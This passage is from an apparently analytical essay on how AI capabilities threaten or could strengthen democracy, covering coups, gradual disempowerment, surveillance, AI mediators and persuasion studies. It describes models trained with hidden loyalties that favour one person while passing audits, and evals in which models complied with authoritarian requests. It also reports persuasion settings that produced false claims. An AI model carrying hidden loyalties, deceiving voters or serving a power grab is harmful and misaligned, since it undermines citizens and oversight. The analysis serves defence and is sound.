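Suppose the same model is available in two countries, and people use it to send supporters of one candidate to the wrong polling place. In the first country there are 20 attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success. A successful attempt misleads 5,000 voters, but half of them learn the truth in time to vote. The expected loss is 20 × 0.1 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 votes. In the second country, weaker laws lead to 40 attempts, slower warnings raise the chance of success to 20 percent, and none of the misled voters learn the truth in time. The expected loss is 40 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 40,000 votes. If the targeted candidate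 would otherwise have won by 10,000 votes in each country, the expected loss would change the winner only in the second.

On this view, a capability threshold is the point at which an AI system's ability exceeds a particular society's defences against it. A country can therefore cross the threshold without any new model, for example when its local newspapers close or its election office loses experienced staff. It can also move back below the threshold by rebuilding them. This makes it harder for a developer that sells one model worldwide to set a limit, because a limit strict enough for the least protected country would deny useful abilities to people everywhere else.

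Tests of models are still necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor are planning a system to detect when AI agents become capable enough that they could transform a field, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say that reaching such a threshold is necessary but not always sufficient for an effect. An election authority would have to combine a developer's test results with its own knowledge of local weaknesses. It would also need to know how attackers actually use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor find a striking lack of research on this.

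### When defences are late or uneven

Past technologies give some reason to expect that societies will adapt to AI, but less reason to expect that they will adapt in time. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall partly to seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. By 1970, however, cars had been common in some countries for about half a century. Governments also took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

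AI may leave societies much less time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available abilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, so a new ability could spread well before the next national election. Bernardi and colleagues accept that problems may arrive faster than societies can solve them and that some damage may be permanent. They therefore want adaptation to complement controls on models, and recommend releasing new systems in stages to give others time to prepare.

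Strengthening defences also requires legislators, agencies, businesses and local officials to work together for years, which governments often organise badly. Restricting a company may take only a single executive order. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government has a poor record on strengthening defences, and Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their case for preferring resilience to restrictions depends on governments becoming better at ordinary policymaking, and supporters of stricter limits on models can reasonably doubt that they will.

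Defences also vary within countries. A capital city may have a well-funded election office while a rural district relies on one part-time technician. An attacker can choose which district to target, so a country's average protection may be a poor guide to its risk, especially when a few districts decide the result.

A temporary advantage can also become permanent. A party can copy its rival's tools for the next election, but it has a real chance to benefit from them only if that election is fair. In the meantime the winner may replace judges, pressure newspapers and rewrite the electoral law. In Venezuela, for example, Hugo Chávez gradually used legal means to remove institutions that could block him, though AI played no part. Opponents have time to catch up when courts and election officials are independent of the government, but even an advantage that lasts for one election may become permanent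 if the winner can appoint all the judges and officials.

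## The view that the decisive threshold is replacing the people whom rulers need

A leader who appoints every judge and official still needs them to follow orders, and sometimes they don't. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, enough legislators got into the building to vote the decree down, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed this outcome partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

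Some researchers think the most important threshold for democracy is the point at which AI can do the work of the people a ruler depends on. Soldiers and police enforce the ruler's orders, officials handle cases, engineers keep systems running and taxpayers fund the government. All of them can refuse, and a ruler who expects a refusal may never give the order. If an AI system does the same work and obeys whoever controls it, that check disappears without any change to the constitution.

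The argument doesn't require AI to persuade anyone, so tests of manipulation would not detect this kind of shift. It doesn't require AI to malfunction either, since, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, AI can alter relations of power while behaving as its operators intend. A ruler with unreliable subordinates would want a system that reliably follows instructions.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

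*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this argument to illegal seizures of power. Someone planning a coup has always needed many accomplices, any of whom might back out or reveal the plan. AI could reduce that number if leaders replaced staff with AI workforces loyal to them personally. Civil servants owe a duty to the law and know that a court may later ask about a particular order, whereas an AI system has whatever loyalties its developers and operators give it, and thousands of copies can share them.

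A model's loyalty could also be hidden. An insider at a developer might train a model to serve its customers well on nearly every task while secretly favouring one person's interests. Several ministries could then buy the same model, each believing it neutral. Developers use AI to help build new AI, so a hidden loyalty might pass from one model to the next.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are also concerned about exclusive access, in which a few people in a company or government can use far more capable AI systems than anyone else. The people responsible for overseeing them would then lack comparable AI assistance. Google, as described earlier, considers its ordinary controls sufficient protection against misuse by its own staff, but such controls are weakest against the executives who can change them.

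nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, tries to put numbers on these dangers. If superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. These are largely gut estimates with wide ranges, as nonplus says. The breakdown is more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

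The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Thresholds that a developer sets for itself would be of little use against such a partnership, because the developer would be one of the partners.

### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that needs no plotters. It argues that governments serve their people partly because of elections and partly because they depend on the people they govern. States that needed skilled workers built schools, and states that needed large armies had reason to extend political rights. Even autocracies have needed people to staff their police.

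AI could weaken this dependence through ordinary budget decisions. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's output, the government would raise most of its revenue from the profits they generate. It would then lose less tax revenue than it would today if it let its schools decline, and less production if it ignored a general strike. Competition between states would encourage the same shift, since a state that kept people in these roles might fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

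Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much of what the state did.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, would make citizens depend on the state for income just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues for taxing AI use early, while governments still have a reason to look after their people.

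Both works draw on rentier states, countries whose governments are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* exaggerates in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But they still fit the milder version of the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which citizens are comfortable but have little say in government. Norway is a better counterexample because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens and needs their labour.

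The slow route also needs much more automation than a coup would. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of US output had stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, so on that measure the process had barely begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people steadily lose power. The objection is fair, because a country whose institutions were breaking down might also struggle to build power stations and data centres.

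### Surveillance, legal takeovers and private power

AI could replace some of the people rulers need before it can run the economy. By 2019, at least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance. Older tools transcribed speech or matched a face, and analysts had to combine the results. Newer models can interpret sound, video and text at once, and an AI agent could act on what it found, for example by opening a file on someone. The state would then need fewer informants and analysts, and fewer people would know what it was doing.

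Accurate surveillance is hard because few people in any population are organising against the government. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 organisers of a banned movement, and a surveillance system correctly flags 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and almost 100,000 other people. A stricter standard would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more organisers, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls a choice between backlash and blind spots. The paper's main example is China, which has swung between tightening its controls and abruptly loosening them.

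But a ruler may not need accuracy. According to the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, an account of the same research, AI surveillance gets much of its power from the belief that it sees everything. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and gaps in oversight, do not depend on advanced or accurate AI and also appear in democracies. A system could therefore be far too unreliable to decide benefit claims and still frighten people out of protesting.

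Rulers can also watch their own subordinates. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who still had enough leverage to get rid of it.

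Elected leaders who dismantle democracy by legal means, as Chávez did in Venezuela, normally make their own governments less competent. Gunitsky notes that autocrats tend to choose loyal subordinates over capable ones, and so end up with states that govern badly and handle crises poorly. If a mediocre loyalist with good AI tools could run a ministry nearly as well as the expert they replaced, a purge would do much less harm to the leader's government.

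Private companies could gain from the same change. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024, while US employers paid more than $12.5 trillion in wages and salaries. If these companies captured a sixth of those wages by selling AI that does the work, their revenue would double. They would have more money for lobbying and fewer employees who could object to how they spent it. A company would also gain influence over daily life if people did most things online through its AI agent, because it would decide what the agent may do. It would have less of this power if people could easily switch to another agent.

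### Which abilities each route needs

| Route | Abilities needed | How broad and reliable | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | Office work over many steps; for a coup, also physical force | Broad; it must keep a government running when many staff refuse to help | Agents do many office and software tasks but need people to maintain them; machines cannot replace an army |
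| Hidden loyalty | Favouring one person without detection | Narrow, but it must survive audits | Researchers have trained hidden behaviours into models in experiments; no government is publicly known to have bought such a model |
| Exclusive access | Planning, hacking or weapons design well beyond what rivals have | Narrow, if the lead is large | Developers hold models they have not released; how long any lead lasts is uncertain |
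| AI surveillance | Matching faces, messages and records | Narrow; a ruler can tolerate many errors | In wide use |
| States that need citizens less | Most paid work in the economy | Very broad, and reliable enough for employers to prefer it | Not reached |

Governments have announced plans that go well beyond this. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. These are targets and opinions, and large public-sector reforms usually run late. But a ruler would not have to automate whole jobs, because a small trusted staff could assign tasks to AI agents and check the results.

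### An agency of 1,000 staff

Suppose a pensions agency has 1,000 staff who share the work equally. The government orders it to stop paying known supporters of the opposition, and 400 of the staff would comply while 600 would refuse. The agency can manage with 80 percent of its work done, but below that everyone's pension is late and the government has to back down.

Without AI, the refusal leaves only 40 percent of the work done, and the order fails. Now let *a* be the share of the work that AI does. If the agency cuts jobs in step with automation and chooses whom to keep, it can hold on to all 400 compliant staff, and

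work done despite a refusal = *a* + 0.4.

This reaches 80 percent when *a* is 0.4. The agency still employs 600 people at that point, and 200 of them would refuse the order, but their refusal no longer stops the order from being carried out.

If the agency instead cuts jobs at random, 40 percent of the remaining staff would comply, and the work done is *a* + 0.4 × (1 − *a*). The government can then ignore a refusal only once AI does two-thirds of the work, which leaves about 333 jobs. Who stays therefore matters almost as much as the share of work AI does, and no one could tell from employment figures alone that anything had changed.

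In real agencies, some tasks matter far more than others. If payments cannot go out until one of ten human officers approves them, those ten could stop an order by all refusing, even if 95 percent of the work were automated. Conversely, a government that automated only the payment approvals might remove the most important opportunity to refuse while eliminating very few jobs.

This can happen without anyone planning it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), loss of control can build up through many local decisions to delegate, often rational ones. Each manager at the pensions agency might automate a task only to shorten the waiting list. A later government could then use the result for a purpose none of them intended.

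Returning to human staff may also be slow. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes in its model that people lose 9 percent of a skill each year they don't use it. At that rate, staff who had not assessed a claim for five years would have about 62 percent of their former skill (0.91⁵). The 9 percent is a rough figure from studies of quite different settings, so staff in a pensions office could lose skills faster or slower.

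### Objections and replies

Governing by force takes more than software. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, but human plotters would face some of the same difficulties. Somebody has to occupy the parliament building, and autonomous weapons need fuel, spare parts and repairs. The summary of Jie (Jason) Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) makes a related point about surveillance, that "seeing is not enforcing" and a regime's henchmen can still disobey.

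This is a strong objection to the idea that a company or a small group of outsiders could soon take over a country. It is weaker when the person seizing power is a president, who already commands an army and only needs fewer of its members to refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military competition will push commanders to replace human operators, and asks whether military AI can leave room for the human disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

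Rulers also need people to accept their rule. Most taxpayers pay without a visit from the police, and no government could force all of them at once. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still takes to the streets. It also accepts that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, which is hard to measure because nobody can count protests that never took place. The deeper problem is that rulers care about public acceptance largely because losing it leads to lost taxes, strikes and mutinies. AI might reduce the damage these do, so the need for legitimacy limits rulers today but may limit them less over time.

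Another protection is that power is still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Rivals have good reason to stop anyone who gets too far ahead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that concentrated power alone does not show that people will lose control permanently, because one must also explain why courts, competitors and voters would fail to correct it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* likewise counts a case as extreme only if someone gains power through AI, others lose theirs and the change becomes entrenched.

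These are good reasons to doubt that a few people will soon rule the world. They are less reassuring for citizens of any one country, because a world with many competing powers can still contain many dictatorships.

### Models that refuse, and people who control them

Developers could train AI systems to refuse, as a conscientious official would. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether five leading models would do so, using 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. When the requests were made openly, the Claude and ChatGPT models resisted all of them and Gemini resisted most, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. Grok accepted a request for a court reform that would end judicial independence while looking like modernisation.

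The models refused less often when Hall described the purpose in milder terms. When the request was a routine change to existing software, all five models complied nearly every time, even though the surrounding code made its authoritarian purpose fairly obvious. One model fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system without questioning what the system was for. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. But a government that automates its work will mostly ask for routine changes, which were the requests the models refused least often.

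The test also used the publicly available versions of the models. Hall notes that it cannot show what an insider with special access could make a model do, and a government that held a model's weights could try to train it not to refuse.

Some people don't want models to refuse governments at all. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows", in Hall's example, could come from an honest agency or a censor, and a model often can't tell which. If it refused whenever it was unsure, a private company would in effect be overruling elected officials. An honest government would lose little if the model were instead trained to obey the law and the agency's written rules rather than whoever is in charge, and to keep records that a court can read.

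Gunitsky's main objection is that automation replaces one group of untrustworthy people with another. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and a ruler usually can't judge their work. They could delay a warning or leave a name off a list without the ruler or his aides noticing. Russia's government seems to know how much it needs such people. When technology workers began leaving the country in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

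Many governments would also depend on foreign suppliers. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the large data centre that is central to the UAE's plans. In June 2026 a US export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ruler who had replaced half the civil service with those models would have been without that half of the workforce during the shutdown.

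Some people can still refuse, but far fewer than before. A few dozen engineers are easier to watch or pay off than tens of thousands of officials, and they may use their leverage to bargain for themselves rather than protect anyone's rights. The objection would also weaken if AI systems could maintain themselves. Gunitsky doesn't expect that in the foreseeable future but mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks it will happen soon.

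### How to detect the shift

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, how complicated legislation has become, how large a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how much traditional democratic procedures still affect what the state does. They admit that measurement is hard because there is often no outside standard for comparison. Legislation such as a tax code can also become more complicated without AI.

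Proposals from 2026 are somewhat more specific. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* looks for observable signs that institutions are losing the capacity to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* favours collecting data over many years, which could reveal a trend too slow for a single inspection to catch. *From Democracies to Autocracies* examines AI systems at ten stages, from design to use, for warning signs such as overreliance on automation. Hall has published the scenarios and results so that others can repeat the test on new models.

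None of these directly measures whether a refusal would still work. In the pensions agency, the relevant measure is the share of the work that would continue if everyone unwilling to carry out an unlawful order stayed at home. An auditor could estimate part of it by listing the posts whose holders can stop a payment or an arrest and checking what staff can still do with the AI switched off. Estimating how many people would refuse is harder, since few will say so in a survey their employer might read.

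The government being audited would also control most of the data, and a hidden loyalty would not show up in staffing records. To get reliable figures, a legislature would need to require them by law before most of the work was automated, and give the job to auditors the government cannot dismiss.

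## The view that capable AI can improve collective decisions

AI abilities that could let a ruler manage without citizens could also give citizens a larger part in public decisions. For example, a model that can process a thousand benefit claims can also read a thousand opinions on a new bus route. Some researchers therefore see certain capability thresholds as worth reaching. These thresholds are minimum requirements, because a system that misreads people's opinions would do more harm than good in a public debate.

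Supporters of this view start from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want every voice to count equally, as many people as possible to take part, and those people to think carefully. A referendum can achieve the first two without much careful thought. A citizens' assembly combines equality with careful thought, but only for a small group. Online forums are open to anyone, but organised interests can dominate them. Trying to achieve all three can be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US officials rewriting the rules for allocating donated kidneys after many rounds of public consultation. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

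### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built by researchers at Google DeepMind. The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Like some human mediators, it deals with each person privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept.

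Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person spends about five minutes writing a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings. Under this rule, near-identical drafts do not split the vote. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, which decides the winner.
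5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants rank these, then choose between the best revised statement and the original winner.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. When the researchers tested versions with parts missing, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The system's ability to predict what people will accept therefore matters more than its ability to write well.

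### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, with some training and a cash bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. A professional mediator would be a harder test. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed with them more when the researchers controlled for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

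Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together. However, an exploratory analysis found that groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from private mediation rather than from AI. In that case, AI's main advantage is speed, since the machine wrote a statement in seconds and people took minutes.

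The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent after the critiques. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly had no expert testimony, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants. If all five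 people in a group believe the same falsehood, their agreed statement may repeat it.

Evidence from other settings is encouraging but limited. Gelauff and colleagues (2023) found that participants on a Stanford platform rated discussions with an automated mediator as highly on several measures as discussions with a human one. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues still considered it an open question whether people would take part in good faith when a real political decision was at stake.

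A reasonable minimum standard would require such a mediator to give minority opinions at least their proportional weight and to predict everyone's preferences about equally well, including those of people who write in non-standard English, whom language models may understand less accurately. A high score on general tests would not show that it does either. In 2024, the small model trained for this task outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions. Today's models are much stronger, but organisers would still have to test them on this task.

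### Generative social choice

A single agreed statement describes a divided population poorly. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead produce a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people.

Suppose 100 people describe their views on abortion policy, and the organisers want five statements that each represent 20 of them. A language model looks for a statement that a group of 20 would all rate highly, then predicts how each person would rate it. The process assigns the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings to that statement, sets them aside, and repeats these steps with the remaining people until it has five statements.

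Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list satisfies "balanced justified representation". With *n* people and *k* statements, if a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some possible statement at *θ* or higher, at least one member of the group is matched to a statement that they rate at *θ* or higher. In the example, if 20 people would all give the same statement 5 out of 6, they cannot all be matched to statements that they rate below 5. The guarantee covers any statement that anyone could write, whereas older tools such as Polis, an online consultation platform used in Taiwan, choose only among statements that participants have submitted.

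The guarantee promises a good match to only one member of the group, and it does not cover smaller groups. The list would need 50 statements to cover any group of 2 percent, the example used earlier for consultation summaries.

The proof also assumes that the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts every rating perfectly. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its predictions of ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 were off by 0.93 points on average. The full process still did well in a pilot on abortion policy, where 84 of 100 US residents in a new sample said that the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

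Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the subtitle *The Next Generation*, worked out how errors weaken the guarantee. If every predicted rating is within *β* points of the truth, and the statements the model writes can fall short by *δ* points, then

possible loss in rating = 2*β* + *δ*.

With *β* = 1 and *δ* = 0, people who would all have rated some statement 5 might all be matched to statements they rate only 3. If the model also finds statements with only 80 percent of the support the best ones would have, the guarantee covers groups of 25 rather than 20 (20 ÷ 0.8).

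Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other procedure could guarantee a smaller loss in rating with the same prediction errors, so the guarantee depends directly on the model's accuracy. Organisers who can accept a loss of two points need every prediction to be within one point of the truth. GPT-4o's average error was 0.93, which suggests that many of its predictions were off by more than one point. In simulations, the process did much better than this worst case.

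### Summaries of large consultations

Boehmer and colleagues used their method to summarise comments by 41 people from an online consultation on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The summary scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6 for how well it represented them, while a summary that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt scored 3.06. But GPT-4o also assigned the scores, and the residents did not rate either summary.

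Another of their tests used patients' reviews of an obesity drug. A summary that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews scored 3.15, while one it wrote from a single prompt containing all the reviews scored 2.75. The full method scored 3.39. A model may have learned enough about what patients usually say to write a plausible summary without evidence from these particular patients, and if a public consultation were summarized that way, there would be no point in responding to it.

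A minimum standard for consultation summaries should require them to be clearly better than a summary written without reading the submissions. It should also test separately whether they include unusual views. For example, an office could add a few submissions with rare but serious concerns to a test batch and check whether the summary mentions them.

Checking gets harder as consultations grow. Tessler and colleagues point out that people would struggle to tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions included any that the model had invented. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results ten at a time. Residents could check the statement from their own table. However, an unusual view held by one person at each table might drop out of every table's statement, even though 100 residents shared it.

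In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) observes that researchers know much better how to evaluate a translation than a summary of a political debate. Reber's project also proposes tools that explain bills and compare candidates' programmes. Errors in their output are easier to find because anyone can check it against the original text, so a minimum capability threshold could include a maximum rate of factual errors and a requirement of similar accuracy for every party.

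### AI delegates

Mediators and summaries still require people to write down their views on every question, whereas an AI delegate would take part for them. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for AI to support proxy voting, in which one person votes on another's behalf. A delegate could also negotiate the wording of a shared position.

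Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested a public platform of this kind in *Habermolt*. Each user has an agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join debates without asking the user, write an opinion for them, propose a group statement and rank other agents' proposals. The platform combines the rankings using the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out something the agent may have got wrong.

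The agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own tendencies were replacing users' views, although only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who agree will naturally sound alike. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion, but the others may have been satisfied or may never have checked.

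Shared errors like these could change a result even if most delegates were accurate. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people support a proposal and 480 oppose it. If delegates vote wrongly for 10 percent of each side, the proposal receives 468 + 48 = 516 votes and still passes. If they vote wrongly for 10 percent of the supporters but none of the opponents, it receives only 468 and fails, even though nearly 95 percent of the delegates voted correctly. A floor for delegates must therefore limit both overall errors and errors that favour one side.

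Delegates also need to predict what a person would think after hearing the arguments. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of rounds. A delegate that perfectly reproduced their original opinions would have missed those changes. Jarrett and colleagues (2025) propose that a delegate should lead the group to the decision it would have reached with the person present. This is a good standard for experiments, but in real use nobody would know what the absent person would have said.

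### Agreement through vague wording

People may agree on a statement because it is vague. "We want a fair and sustainable transport system" would probably win more support than a plan to charge drivers £5 to enter the city centre, but it gives the council nothing to act on. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to maximise approval might produce bland statements in large groups, although they found that the statements in their groups of five were informative.

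Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a group statement. Their platform's method produced the most representative statements, but two AI judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practical detail. A single prompt asking for specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how representative the resulting statement was. In clear-cut comparisons with a basic summary, one judge chose it 26 percent of the time and the other 87 percent. A tension between broad support and practical detail is plausible, but these scores don't reliably measure its size.

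A mediator can avoid some vagueness by stating where people disagree, for instance that everyone wants less traffic but half the group opposes a charge. A list of opposing statements, as in generative social choice, does the same for a larger population. Neither fully answers Volpe's objection, summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that aiming for consensus misreads Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be structured around reaching it. On this view, a debate can succeed even if it leaves people divided.

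### Power over the mediator

Whoever configures an AI mediator can influence the final statement without writing any of it, by choosing how the system combines participants' ratings. Suppose four people rate statement A at 6 and a fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate statement B at 4. A rule that adds up the ratings selects A, by 25 to 20, while one that protects the least satisfied person selects B. Both rules are defensible, and participants may not know which one the system uses.

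Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine gives humans a secondary role in deliberation. The choice of training data and of the system's goal also reflects a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that participants may trust the machine partly because they misunderstand such design choices, according to *Letter in Science (2025)*, from the research group MINT. If so, high ratings for fairness are weak evidence that a system is fair.

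Human mediators also have power over a discussion, and nobody can repeat their work with different settings. Organisers of an AI mediator could publish its voting rule, let participants correct its predictions about them, and run the same opinions through a second system to see whether the result changes. These safeguards work only if the organisers choose to use them. A government that wanted a particular answer could run several versions privately and publish the one that best suited it, so an independent body should fix the settings before anyone submits an opinion.

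### The value of taking part

Even a perfectly accurate AI delegate would not replace the benefits of taking part in a discussion. People who discuss a decision have to give reasons to others who will live with the consequences, and they may come to take those people's interests more seriously. They also gain experience of governing themselves. If organisers simulate a neglected minority's views, its members have still not taken part, and nobody has had to listen to them.

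For people who value participation in itself, it is not enough for AI delegates to meet a minimum capability threshold. In their view, some decisions should stay with people however accurate or capable AI becomes.

Supporters reply that most people cannot attend a meeting on every issue that affects them, and that democracies already rely on delegation to legislators, parties and unions. An AI delegate might give someone a say in a decision they would otherwise have missed. This is a good argument for delegates that speak for people who would have been absent anyway, but it fails if people stop attending because their agent can go instead. Organisers could check for this by comparing attendance before and after introducing delegates.

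The objection has less force against mediators, because participants still write their own opinions, criticise the drafts and vote. But they lose the chance to meet, which can build trust and empathy. The CACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen this human side of deliberation. For example, a town could use AI to summarise residents' submissions and draft options, which residents would then discuss in person.

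Another reason to keep people in charge of binding decisions is that those on the losing side need to be able to see how they lost. Almost anyone can follow a vote count, but very few people could check a model's prediction of how they would have voted.

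## Do persuasive AI conversations change votes?

If chatbots could change enough minds before election day, whoever paid for them could decide the election even if every vote were counted accurately. People who want developers to set a manipulation threshold think this could happen, while the sceptics described earlier doubt that enough voters would sit through the conversations. Researchers have measured how much a conversation changes the views of the people who have it, and have begun to measure how many people would have one.

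### How far one conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. In them, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to rely on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, about 27 percent more. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

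Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Later training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the user's opinion most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the GPT-4o of August 2024. Across all the training methods, persuasiveness rose by as much as 51 percent. A threshold based on model size would miss a small model like this one, which someone could run on a laptop without any developer being able to monitor it.

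Giving the models information about each user added less than 1 point to their persuasive effect. This lends little support to the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal data. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect much better.

The more persuasive settings also produced less accurate claims. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. For a system that combined the most persuasive settings, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of claims inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a side effect of making so many claims, though a voter would still believe some of the false ones.

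### Are chatbots better than campaign advertisements?

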